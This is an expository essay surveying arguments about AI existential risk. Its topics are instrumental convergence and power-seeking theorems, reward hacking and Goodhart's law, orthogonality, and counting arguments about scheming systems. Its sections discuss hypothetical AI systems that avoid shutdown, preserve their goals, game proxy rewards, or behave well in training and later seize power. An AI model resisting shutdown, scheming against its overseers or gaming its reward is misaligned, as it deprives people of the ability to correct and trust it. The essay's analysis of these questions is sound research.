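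In *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, the philosopher Adam Bales concludes that the inference fails even if advanced AI does avoid exploitation. A money pump also requires someone to offer the trades. A system that never meets such a trader loses nothing through its odd preferences, so training has no losses to penalise.

The conclusion may also be less informative than it sounds. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, a LessWrong post by the AI researcher Rohin Shah, points out that any behaviour maximizes some utility function if such functions can rank whole histories of the universe. A robot that only twitches maximizes the function that gives 1 to the history with exactly those twitches and 0 to every other. To predict anything, a theorist has to add an assumption about the system's goals, such as that they concern the state of the world rather than the system's own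 movements.

### Bostrom's inference and Thorstad's three claims

The second step is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents will probably pursue some subgoals, such as survival and power, because they are useful for most final goals. Stephen Omohundro, an American computer scientist, argued in 2008 that AI systems with very different goals would try to survive, keep their goals, improve themselves and acquire resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar list that also includes better technology. One of his examples is a system whose only final goal is to calculate the digits of pi. More computers would help it calculate more digits, and it would have to stop if someone switched it off.

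Bostrom combined this with his orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent at any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. On this view, people can't assume a superintelligence will be kind, but they can predict its subgoals without knowing its final goal. He concluded, with hedges, that existential catastrophe might be the "default outcome" of building one.

In stating instrumental convergence, though, he infers that because certain things would help an agent reach a wide range of goals, many agents will probably pursue them. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, answers that a billion dollars would help him with many of his goals, but he isn't at all likely to try to become a billionaire, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Likewise, an AI whose only goal is to fetch a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources first.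 Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* challenges the premise itself, arguing that neither of two leading accounts of what it means to "promote" a goal supports dangerous convergence.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that discussions of AI risk tend to run together:

- Goal Realization: certain things, such as power, would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals.
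- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: those agents would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

He illustrates the gaps with money. Money would help him with many of his goals, and he pursues some of it by expecting a monthly salary, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An argument for catastrophe needs all three claims, so it is useful to ask how many of them each theorem about power supports.

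### Counting goals

The best-known theorem generalises a simple case. Suppose a system can either let people shut it down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. Its goal is unknown, but assume that it gives the four outcomes different utilities, and that every assignment of those utilities to the outcomes is equally likely. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the best, so staying on is optimal with probability 3/4. If staying on makes k outcomes available, the probability is k/(k + 1).

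Turner, Smith and colleagues proved a much more general version in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, final version 2021). They work with Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning, which trains AI systems by reward. Such a process has a finite set of states and a set of actions, each of which moves the agent between states with fixed probabilities. A reward function gives every state a number. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that maximises total reward, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ for each step.

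To define "most" goals for the theorem, Turner and colleagues take any reward function and consider all its permutations, which assign the same rewards to different states. One action tends to be optimal over another if, for every reward function, at least as many of its permutations favour the first action as favour the second. Under certain conditions on the environment, this holds if the futures available after the first action include a copy of those available after the second, with the states relabelled. Whenever a reward function favours the action with fewer options, swapping the rewards between matching states gives another reward function that favours the action with more.

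The result about shutdown concerns agents that maximize their average reward over an unlimited future, for which only the states they end up in matter. An agent can never leave the shutdown state. If it could have settled in several other states instead, most permutations of the rewards among states put the highest reward somewhere other than shutdown, so avoiding shutdown tends to be optimal. In Pac-Man, for example, being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while a living player can still reach thousands of others. Avoiding the ghost is therefore optimal for most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's usual score.

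Turner and colleagues also define power, as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They write it in capitals, and measure it by the best result an agent could get from a state onwards, averaged over possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V\*(s, γ) is the greatest total discounted reward available from state s, and E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s, because the agent can no longer influence it, and the fraction in front keeps the total finite as γ approaches 1. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state where the agent can choose between two places to settle has a POWER of about 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. With three places, it is about 3/4.

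An action that gives an agent more power in this sense isn't always optimal. In an example in the paper's appendix, going north keeps three endings open, while going north-east keeps only two of them. North has more POWER (3/4 against 2/3), but it is optimal for only a third of goals, because it is a detour unless the extra ending is the best one.

The theorem assumes an optimal agent in a finite environment. Turner and colleagues caution that agents often have incomplete information in real tasks and that trained systems are rarely optimal. They state that they have not proved that a superintelligence would seek power. The theorem also counts every permutation of a reward function equally, which is the implicit assumption that matters most for estimating a probability. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good reward functions, so some permutations are more likely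 than others.

The small case shows how much this can matter. Suppose that training gives 90% of systems a goal that ranks shutdown first, and that the goals of the remaining 10% are symmetric, as before. The probability that staying on is optimal is then

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075

or 7.5% instead of 75%. If training instead gives 90% of systems a goal that ranks one of the other three outcomes first, the probability is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.75, or 97.5%. The same theorem holds in all three cases. Turning its count into a probability requires knowledge of how training distributes goals, or else a principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities get equal probability when nothing favours one over another.

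For an optimal agent whose goal is a random permutation, Turner and colleagues establish a form of Goal Pursuit, because the optimal action already takes account of every disadvantage in the model. For a trained system, they establish little more than Goal Realization. The theorem also covers only part of what people mean by power, namely keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues present the further claim that agents would accumulate resources at others' expense as a conjecture.

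### Power without knowing the goals

Tarsney wants a result that depends less on reinforcement learning. His agents face a decision tree, a branching diagram of choices and chance events in which each path ends in one of a finite set of at least three outcomes. Each position in the tree gives the agent a set of lotteries, or probability distributions over outcomes, it could bring about by planning its later choices. Tarsney defines power as having a wider range of lotteries to choose from.

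He represents ignorance about the agent's goals with a random agent, an expected utility maximizer whose utility function is randomly generated. The process that generates it must treat all outcomes alike, rule out no utility function in advance, and have zero probability of producing an agent that is indifferent between everything. He then defines three strengths of convergence for a standard, such as giving more power, by which option X is better than option Y. The standard is weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose X as Y, strictly convergent if it is more likely to choose X, and absolutely convergent if it chooses X with probability 1. Each must hold for every process that meets the three conditions.

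Whether power passes depends on how one defines a "wider range", and Tarsney tries four definitions.

| Tarsney's definition | X gives more power than Y if | A random agent |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | X offers every lottery that Y offers, and others | is more likely to choose X |
| Interiority | X extends what Y offers in every direction | chooses X with probability 1 |
| Permuted inclusion | X offers a copy of Y's lotteries with the outcomes relabelled, and others | is at least as likely to choose X |
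| Permuted interiority | X extends such a relabelled copy in every direction | is more likely to choose X |

Survival fits the first definition fairly well. An agent that survives can usually get whatever its destruction would have brought about by doing nothing, and it has other options too. Free information also fits, since an agent can always ignore it. Money and computing power come closer to the second definition, but only if they help with every possible goal.

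These definitions leave many pairs of options unranked, because real choices usually open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no definition could rank every pair and still predict what random agents do. His proof holds for three or more outcomes. With four outcomes, for example, option X might let the agent veto one and leave each of the others with a probability of 1/3, while option Y lets it pick a favourite, which gets a probability of 1/2, and leaves the others with 1/6 each. It is not clear which option gives the agent more power.

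An agent that is happy with any outcome except one should take the veto, which gives it an expected utility of 1, rather than option Y, which gives it 5/6. An agent that cares for only one outcome should choose Y, which gives it 1/2, rather than the veto, which gives it 1/3. Which choice is more likely therefore depends on whether the process that generates the goals produces mostly easily pleased agents or mostly demanding ones, and if we know nothing about the agent's goals, we don't know this either.

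An agent's behaviour is easier to predict if it has a good chance of gaining absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No utility maximizer can do better than that, whatever it wants. Real agents could at most come close, but near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney therefore thinks that instrumental convergence could be informative about a system with a good chance of controlling the world, but much less so about systems in a world like today's, where pursuing power is risky and even the most powerful people can't hope for near-absolute power.

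Whether a rational agent should seek near-absolute power depends on its chance of success and on what it expects if it doesn't try. Suppose an agent values such power at 0.95, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a failed attempt at 0. If it expects an outcome worth 0.1 without seeking power, it should try whenever its chance of success is above 0.1/0.95, or about 11%. If it expects 0.5, it needs a chance of about 53%, and if it expects 0.9, about 95%. An agent that already expects to do well might therefore leave humanity alone, even though it would take that power if success were certain.

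Because Tarsney defines convergence by what agents choose, his random agents support Goal Pursuit, but only where his definitions rank the options. He doesn't claim Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Power in his sense need not even be scarce. If friends ordering a pizza are all so deferential that each would accept any toppings another suggested, each of them has absolute power over the pizza. He expects power to be at least partly a matter of rivalry between agents that want different things and won't defer, but leaves that for future work. He also gives no argument that real systems would have anything like random goals.

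### What random desires predict

Gallow also begins with a superintelligence, which he calls Sia, whose desires are chosen at random, but he reaches a less alarming conclusion. He assigns a probability distribution to how well each complete way the world could turn out satisfies Sia's desires. These distributions all have the same mean, are symmetric around it, and are independent of one another. A complete world includes the choice that led to it, so Sia may care about how she gets something as well as what she gets. For example, she might prefer to keep calculating pi rather than stop to conquer anyone.

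In a single decision between two acts, Sia is equally likely to choose either, whatever the acts are. With more than two acts, the odds can shift. If Gallow also assumes that the degrees of satisfaction follow the same normal distribution, Sia is more likely to choose an act that leaves less to chance, because an act spread over many possible worlds averages out the good and the bad, so its expected utility is seldom the highest. In one illustration, Gallow gets probabilities of 38%, 33% and 29% for three acts, instead of a third each. He sees no reason why gaining technology or resources should generally leave less to chance, and self-improvement might leave more, because Sia can't foresee what an improved Sia would choose.

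When agents make a sequence of decisions, they are biased towards options that leave them more choices later. Suppose that Sia sees a different prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. If there are four prizes, each equally likely to be her favourite, she passes up the first with a probability of 3/4. This is the shutdown case again, and Gallow agrees with Turner and colleagues that the bias exists.

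He denies that it amounts to a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can choose between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette, which kills her one time in six but offers her the same choice again if she lives. Roulette can lead to more choices, so random desires tend to favour it. Killing off humanity could also leave Sia with fewer choices, since other agents force decisions on her. And a bias can make an act more likely while leaving it improbable. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but hardly anyone picks either.

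The third bias Gallow finds is towards keeping one's desires, which is on Bostrom's list. Suppose that Sia can either keep her desires and choose between two prizes, or adopt new desires that will make her take the first. If she keeps her desires, she gets whichever of two possible futures she prefers. If she changes them, she gets a third future, in which she has the first prize and the new desires. If her desires about these futures are independent and identically distributed, keeping them is the better choice two times in three. But Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality, the requirement to take suitable means to one's goals, doesn't require an agent to preserve those goals, because an agent that has dropped a goal can no longer fail to take the means to it. Gallow's calculation still holds if Sia judges the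 change beforehand, by the desires she has then.

Gallow supports Goal Pursuit for keeping desires and keeping choices open in certain kinds of decision, but rejects it for most of the rest of Bostrom's list. His result assumes that Sia can care how an outcome comes about. Someone who expects real systems to care mainly about end results can reject that assumption, but needs evidence about what training produces.

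### From some power to all of it

None of these theorems establishes Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which requires an agent to want power badly enough to disempower everyone else. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne give the example of nation-states, which seek power without destroying every competitor, partly because they may place at least a modest value on foreigners' welfare.

Thorstad's main target is the theorem of Turner and colleagues, to which he raises three objections. First, he argues that a tendency to avoid shutdown would help explain why people couldn't stop a system already trying to disempower humanity, but not why the system was trying to do so in the first place. A defender could reply that the surest way to avoid being switched off is to disempower anyone able to do it. Thorstad accepts that this would answer his objection if agents saw full disempowerment as necessary for avoiding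 shutdown, but Turner and colleagues don't prove that agents would be in such circumstances.

His next objection replaces shutdown with "Dreamland", a network of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep, that the system can move between but never leave. Suppose Dreamland has nine states in the small case. A system that stays outside can still choose among three outcomes, but there are now twelve in all, so staying outside is optimal for only 25% of goals. With a large enough Dreamland, nearly all goals favour going in. If the counting argument is sound, engineers can remove the danger by adding harmless states.

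The natural reply is that a sophisticated system wouldn't care which sheep it was counting and would treat all nine states as one. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but it abandons the counting argument. Once the theorist has to ask which differences between outcomes a system cares about, counting the outcomes on each side is no longer enough. The even split between outcomes had the same problem, because Scott Alexander's critics could divide the outcomes in different ways.

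Thorstad's last objection is that we learn little about an agent by permuting its values. He imagines being able to help an old lady across the street or to rob, blackmail or murder her, and values these options at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Helping comes first in 6 of the 24 permutations of those values, and a crime comes first in the other 18, the same 3/4 as in the shutdown case. But nobody would conclude that Thorstad was lucky not to be a criminal, or that he would be more likely to become one if someone thought of further crimes. His upbringing didn't give him random values, and he expects that training won't give a superintelligence random values either.

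He is right that the count isn't a probability, but his own optimism about training also needs evidence, and some of what he offers is weak. He asked GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. That is some evidence that the model can recognise a monstrous plan, but much weaker evidence about what a more capable system would do if it could carry one out. Tarsney, who takes no view on how hard alignment will be, points out that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligence would be more than enough to worry about.

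Inferring Catastrophic Goal Pursuit from Goal Pursuit requires a premise about the strength of an agent's values. A system that puts slightly too much value on people drinking green tea is misaligned, but harmlessly. Thorstad describes two kinds of misalignment that could be catastrophic. In one, the system gives far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people. In the other, it gives that harm considerable weight but values something else so much that an achievable amount of it outweighs the harm. For example, a system might value disempowering humanity at −1,000 and each paperclip at a millionth of a unit. A trillion paperclips would then be worth 1,000,000, a thousand times the loss. If the system instead placed no value on additional paperclips after the first billion, they could never be worth more than 1,000 in total, so it would gain nothing by disempowering humanity to make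 them.

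## Inferring goals from how optimization works

The theorems about power either treat a superintelligence's goals as random or leave them unspecified. In practice, its developers would produce it by optimization, repeatedly adjusting a system to raise its score on some measure. Several arguments about what goals the system would have are based on this fact.

### Selecting by an imperfect score

Developers rarely have a direct measure of what they care about, so they use a proxy, a measure that usually correlates with it. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) gives the example of universities that reject their most qualified applicants to look more selective and improve their ratings.

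How much is lost depends on the proxy's errors. Suppose each candidate's score U is its true value V plus an independent error X, and that both follow normal distributions (bell curves) with a mean of 0. The expected true value of a candidate with score u is then

E[V | U = u] = u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If the two variances are equal, the expected true value is half the score. Take the standard deviation of true value as the unit. The best of 100 candidates will score about 3.5 on average and have a true value of about 1.8. The best of a million will score about 6.9 and have a true value of about 3.4. The winner is always worse than it looks, but harder selection still finds better candidates.

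This can fail if the error is heavy-tailed, which means that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true value of candidates that score above a threshold falls back towards the average of all candidates as the threshold rises. For example, suppose true value is still normal but the error exceeds x with probability 1/x², for any x above 1. Candidates that score at least 10 then have an expected true value of about 0.2, compared with about 5.1 under the normal error, and those that score at least 100 have about 0.02. When both are normal, a score of 10 is most likely to come from about 5 of each, while a heavy-tailed error usually produces such a score almost alone.

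Kwa and his co-authors studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots. Developers fit a reward model to people's ratings of answers, then train the chatbot to score well on it, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour. If the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, the penalty may not help. A chatbot that gives an answer with a score of a million once in every 10,000 replies raises its average score by 100, although its behaviour has hardly changed and its answers are no more useful.

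When Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, the scores looked mostly light-tailed. That would rule out this failure if the errors were also independent of true value, but they probably aren't. Earlier experiments had found that optimizing too hard against small reward models made answers worse, and Kwa and colleagues think dependent errors explain this. In one of their examples, only candidates with a true value between −1 and 1 have any error. The error is normally distributed and averages zero, but extreme scores still come almost entirely from these candidates, so selecting hard for high scores can't find a true value much above 1.

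The "catastrophe" in the paper's title is that selecting for a high proxy score produces an outcome no better than average. Human extinction would be far worse than average, so an argument that optimization would cause it must show that the proxy and true value conflict. They can conflict when the proxy omits something people value and the system can raise its score by diverting resources from what was omitted. Skalse and colleagues cite a result by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showing that, under certain assumptions of this kind, optimizing the proxy can make the true reward arbitrarily low.

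### Rewards that can be exploited

Skalse and colleagues asked when a higher proxy reward can mean a lower true reward. They call a pair of reward functions hackable if the two functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. One of their examples is a cleaning robot whose owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 each. A proxy that rewards only the attic ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, but the owner prefers the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards both the attic and the bedroom seems safe, because it never ranks two choices of rooms in the opposite order from the owner.

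The proxy is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. Compare a robot that cleans the attic 60% of the time and does nothing else with one that cleans the attic 50% of the time and always cleans the kitchen. The proxy scores the first robot higher, at 0.6 against 0.5, but the second is worth more to the owner, at 1.5 against 0.6. Skalse and colleagues prove a general result for environments with finitely many states and actions. If the robot can use any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value.

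The proof relies on a policy's expected reward being a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. Unless the proxy and the true reward agree, some small change in those frequencies will raise one and lower the other. This remains true among policies that are nearly optimal by the proxy, because they still allow small changes in every direction. If the set of policies is finite, however, there is always some unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward without assigning every policy the same value.

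This theorem is weak evidence about risk because it shows only that a bad trade exists, not that training would find it or that it would matter much. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, since it counts even harmless cases, such as a dishwashing robot that could have earned a low proxy reward by solving climate change instead.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a less strict definition. It requires a proxy to be correlated with the true reward under some base policy, and counts it as hackable only if the policy that scores best on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. By this definition, the proxy for the attic and the bedroom is safe if the base policy cleans no more than two rooms. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, its repaired rewards are not hackable in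 this sense. Whether proxies look hopeless in theory therefore depends heavily on whether they must agree perfectly with the true reward or only lead to policies no worse than the base policy.

### Whether intelligence would correct the goal

A system trained on a flawed reward might end up with a goal its developers never intended. According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, almost any final goal can be combined with any level of intelligence. This implies that people who hope a superintelligence would recognise and correct the mistake can't count on that.

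The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in 2021 that the case for existential risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that a superintelligence would escape human control is about general intelligence, which covers everything people can do with their minds, including ethical reasoning. The orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve whatever goals one has. A system far better than people at ethics would surely see that killing everyone to make paperclips is wrong, and would change its goal.

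Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, accepts that a superintelligence could think about its goals, but argues that it can only judge another goal by its current one. A paperclip maximizer that considers devoting itself to ecosystems instead will compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would produce, and will usually keep its own. It could also understand that killing people breaks the Ten Commandments without caring about them.

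Häggström admits that this reply is somewhat circular, since it assumes that a superintelligence can have a fixed final goal of this kind. The reply would fail if three disputed philosophical claims were all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that knowing them compels such an agent to act on them. He doubts that all three are true. Even if they were, people might not be safe. If morality required maximizing pleasure, for example, a superintelligence might replace humans with matter arranged to feel more of it.

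The mathematician's reply shows that Müller and Cannon haven't found a contradiction. People, too, often understand an ethical argument without being moved by it. But the orthogonality thesis is only the claim that a superintelligent paperclip maximizer is possible, not an estimate of how likely training is to produce one. One position between the two sides, which the researcher Stuart Armstrong suggested to Häggström, is that a system's goals might change as it reflects until they settle at one of a limited number of endpoints. Developers would then need to start the system with goals close enough to a good endpoint.

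### Counting the goals that fit

The counting argument is one way to get from the possibility of dangerous goals to their probability. In its crudest form, the argument is that only a tiny share of possible goals are compatible with human survival, so a superintelligence will probably have one that isn't. But a useful count has to allow for selection. As Carlsmith (2023) points out in *Scheming AIs*, people build cars all the time, even though almost no arrangement of car parts is a working car.

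Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, therefore counts only systems that do well in training. If developers reward a system for collecting gold coins, it may do well because it wants the coins, the reward itself, or something that closely tracks the coins. Each of these goals is fairly specific. But a system that wants as many paperclips as possible over the long run could also collect coins, if it expects that doing well in training will help it gain power later. Carlsmith calls such a system a schemer. The same reasoning applies to systems that want staples or happiness, so there are "more" schemers than non-schemers among the systems that get high reward.

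The training data can't distinguish a schemer from an honest system if both would collect every coin. The likelihood ratio between them is then 1, so no number of collected coins changes the odds. The odds depend on whatever else influences which system training produces. According to the strict counting argument, training is equally likely to produce any individual system that scores well, and most of those systems are schemers, so training will probably produce a schemer.

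Carlsmith doesn't accept this inference. He compares it to guessing where Bob had dinner in a town with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If Bob prefers Mexican food, the number of Chinese restaurants hardly matters, and training may similarly favour one kind of system. He takes more seriously a "hazy" version of the argument, which holds that because there are many ways to end up with a schemer, the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a specific reason to expect otherwise. He admits that this version is not especially principled.

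His overall estimate of the probability of scheming, not of failure, is about 25%, which also takes many other considerations into account. The estimate assumes that the system is goal-directed, somewhat better than human and aware that it is in training, and that developers use the standard methods of 2023.

### The trouble with equal probabilities

The strict argument relies on the principle of indifference to treat all systems that score well as equally likely. A puzzle by the philosopher Bas van Fraassen shows why this is a problem. A factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 centimetres, and outsiders don't know how the sizes are chosen. How likely is the next cube to have a side of 1 centimetre or less?

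If every side length up to 2 centimetres is equally likely, the probability that a cube's side is at most 1 centimetre is 1/2. But one could equally well describe the cubes by their volume, which can be anything up to 8 cubic centimetres. A side of at most 1 centimetre means a volume of at most 1 cubic centimetre, so if every volume is equally likely, the probability is 1/8. If every face area is equally likely, it is 1/4. The rule therefore gives three different probabilities for the same cubes, even though we know no more about them in one case than in another.

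Belrose and Pope (2024) use paradoxes like this one against the counting argument in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. A system's goals have no natural unit for counting, so the share of each kind of goal depends on whether one counts descriptions of goals, patterns of behaviour or settings of the network. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), a blog post, compares this to how Greenland looks almost as big as Africa on some flat maps.

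A commenter on the post replied that friendly goals would have a tiny share on almost any map unless somebody put very specific information into it. The post's author called this "a counting argument about counting arguments" and responded that only a tiny fraction of the possible sets of DNA for an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce legs. But evolution produced many intelligent animals with legs because it selected for them. We don't know how hard it would be to select for AI that doesn't kill people.

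Still, it is hard to avoid the principle of indifference altogether. Someone who has left a bag in one of forty identical lockers, and has no idea which, should not be confident that it is in locker 17. The principle works here because there is only one sensible way to divide up the possibilities, which is not true of goals.

Belrose and Pope also argue that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks can't learn. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible questions and 19,999 possible answers, and the training data contained only 992 problems. A function that gets all 992 right can give any answers to the other 99,999,008 questions. If all such functions were equally likely, the network would have a 1 in 19,999 chance of answering a new question correctly. But networks trained on such problems do learn to answer new ones, even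 though bad solutions are within reach. Other researchers deliberately trained networks that fitted their training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new examples, and found them close to the good networks that ordinary training produces.

### Weighting goals instead of counting them

Commenters on Belrose and Pope's essay, including Evan Hubinger, replied that it should count combinations of the internal settings that training adjusts, rather than functions. Many combinations can produce the same function. Suppose a network has 20 on/off switches. If a simple function needs only 5 of them in exact positions, the other 15 are free, so 2¹⁵, or 32,768, combinations produce it. If a complicated function needs 15 in exact positions, only 2⁵, or 32, combinations produce it. If every combination is equally likely, the simple function is 1,024 times as likely as the complicated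 one. Adding is much simpler than memorizing 992 answers and giving arbitrary answers to everything else, so by this count we should expect networks to learn to add.

The safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued in another comment that counting and simplicity are therefore two forms of the same argument. He thinks both still suggest misalignment, because "helpfulness" takes more information to specify than leaving the goal to chance, and the simplest possible goal would almost certainly not be one that people want. The addition example doesn't refute his argument because he is discussing systems that are already capable of scheming. A paperclip maximizer that behaves well in training and seizes power later is pursuing paperclips throughout, so it hasn't failed to generalize.

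This is a good answer to the charge that counting proves too much, but it relies on the claim that training favours simplicity instead of on ignorance, so the size of that effect matters. Carlsmith thinks it is small. Whatever it wants, a capable system has to understand both honesty and reward, so an intended goal doesn't require it to learn a new concept. He supposes that a network with a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, uses 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes up a millionth of the network, and a simpler goal could save at most about that much.

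A schemer also has to reason from its real goal to the need to do well in training, and keep checking whether it is time to act. If this extra work takes 10 of the 10,000 steps the network needs to compute each output, it uses 0.1% of the computation, a thousand times the share of parameters that the simpler goal saves. Carlsmith presents this as a toy calculation, and it treats a percentage of parameters and a percentage of computation as equally valuable. It may also be out of date. Many current systems reason at length in text before they answer, so ten extra steps could be a much smaller share of the total, although developers can read some of this reasoning.

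Belrose and Pope doubt that a trained system would have a separate goal. They think it would learn many habits of behaviour for different situations, and that "goal" is a label people apply to the result. They imagine a hospital program that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that an internal classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. If the program searched through vastly more plans, it might pick one in which the staff clean the operating theatre forever and never operate, because the classifier rates this as extremely safe. This is another example of Goodhart's law. The program would become useless, but it wouldn't develop ambitions or start blackmailing the hospital's administrators.

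The example is convincing for a program that searches with a crude classifier, but less so for a system that understands the world well enough to see that controlling the hospital would prevent lawsuits, and can plan how to do it. Belrose and Pope are right that calling something a "goal" doesn't create this ability, but developers are trying to build systems that carry out long plans, and people may need to describe such systems by their goals to predict what they will do. Belrose and Pope also think training only has to make a system behave well in every likely situation. That may not be enough for a superintelligence, because a real chance to take over might be unlikely during training but likely afterwards.

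They end by suggesting that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is "perhaps 0.1% or less". Rejecting the counting argument isn't enough to justify such a low figure. They also need evidence that training disfavours schemers, which they offer briefly. For example, neural networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, while a schemer would have to change its behaviour drastically in response to subtle signs that it could escape. This is suggestive, but networks learn to treat "can" and "can't" very differently despite the same preference for smoothness.

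### Looking inside the factory

Knowing how the factory makes its cubes would resolve the paradox. If a worker sets the side length with a dial that is equally likely to stop anywhere, the answer is 1/2. If a machine pours metal into an adjustable mould, with every volume equally likely, the answer is 1/8. The equivalent for AI would be knowing how training moves a system from one set of goals to another.

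Whether training removes schemers depends partly on how much reward they lose by scheming. Carlsmith imagines that there are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) schemer-like goals for every other goal. If each training step could rule out half of the remaining possibilities, 100 well-directed steps would be enough to overcome this ratio, and a large training run may have more than a million steps. But even a million steps may not remove schemers if they score exactly as well as honest systems. Training can select against them if they lose even a little reward by scheming, and developers could increase that loss by giving systems less time to think or by making real chances to escape hard to tell from traps.

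The order in which a system learns things also matters. Before it understands that it is in training, a desire for paperclips will sometimes lead it away from the coins, and training will penalise this. Once it understands, it can collect the coins as a means of getting paperclips. So it would help to know which goals a system has by the time it gains that understanding, and whether further training would still change them. Varied training data can help before then. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay recalls a game-playing agent that learned to run to the right because its coin was always there, but learned to seek the coin once researchers moved it in a small percentage of the levels.

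Some people who defend counting arguments already rely mostly on knowledge of how training works. One commenter on *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* starts with a chance of about 1 in 10⁹⁹⁹⁹ that a randomly chosen superintelligent network would be friendly. He raises this to roughly 20% for a system that developers first train on a large body of data, and to perhaps 50% after further training. He made the numbers up for illustration, and says that "almost all the work" lies in figuring out how the details of training change the starting estimate. If he had started at 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ instead, he would presumably still have ended near 50%, because his final figure comes almost entirely from his opinion of modern training.

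## Extrapolating how capable the system would be

A system with dangerous goals threatens humanity only if it is capable enough to pursue them against human opposition. People estimate a superintelligence's capabilities from physical limits, trends in the performance of existing systems, or models of how AI could speed up its own development.

### What physics permits

The human brain runs on about 20 watts. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. A perfectly efficient computer running on 20 watts could therefore erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. In a 2020 report, Joe Carlsmith judged that 10¹⁵ calculations a second would probably be enough to match the brain, given the right software, although he thought figures a hundred times higher or lower were plausible. Even if each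 calculation erased 1,000 bits, the perfectly efficient computer could do about 7 × 10¹⁸ calculations a second, 7,000 times Carlsmith's estimate. A computer can also be much bigger than a brain, and signals in optical fibre travel more than a million times as fast as nerve impulses.

So physics doesn't cap intelligence at the human level. But we can't use Landauer's limit to predict when AI will reach that level, because that also depends on when someone writes the right software. Nvidia's H100 chip, launched in 2022, already performs roughly 10¹⁵ low-precision calculations a second, yet nobody has the software to make a single one do everything a person can.

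Some critics think the unpredictability of the world limits how useful extra intelligence can be. For example, if the errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measurements a thousand times as precise would extend a useful forecast by only about 20 days, because ten doublings multiply the error by about a thousand. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala accepts that such limits are real but replies that humans may be far from reaching them. The paper's 2016 draft describes a forecasting tournament in which the best amateurs predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than other participants predicted them 100 days ahead.

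That is good evidence that most people are some way from the limit, but weaker evidence about machines, since the best amateurs also had human brains. Sotala concludes only that nobody can rule out AI gaining significant real-world capabilities in a relatively short time.

### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, used comparisons with biology to estimate when someone could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI with an impact at least as large as the industrial revolution's. A brain that does 10¹⁵ calculations a second does about 10²⁴ in its first thirty years. Cotra put the total for evolution, counting the nervous systems of all our ancestors and their contemporaries, at around 10⁴¹. She gave most weight to estimates between these two, based on training a neural network about as powerful as a brain. She combined the estimates with forecasts of chip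 prices, spending and better algorithms, and arrived at a median date of around 2050.

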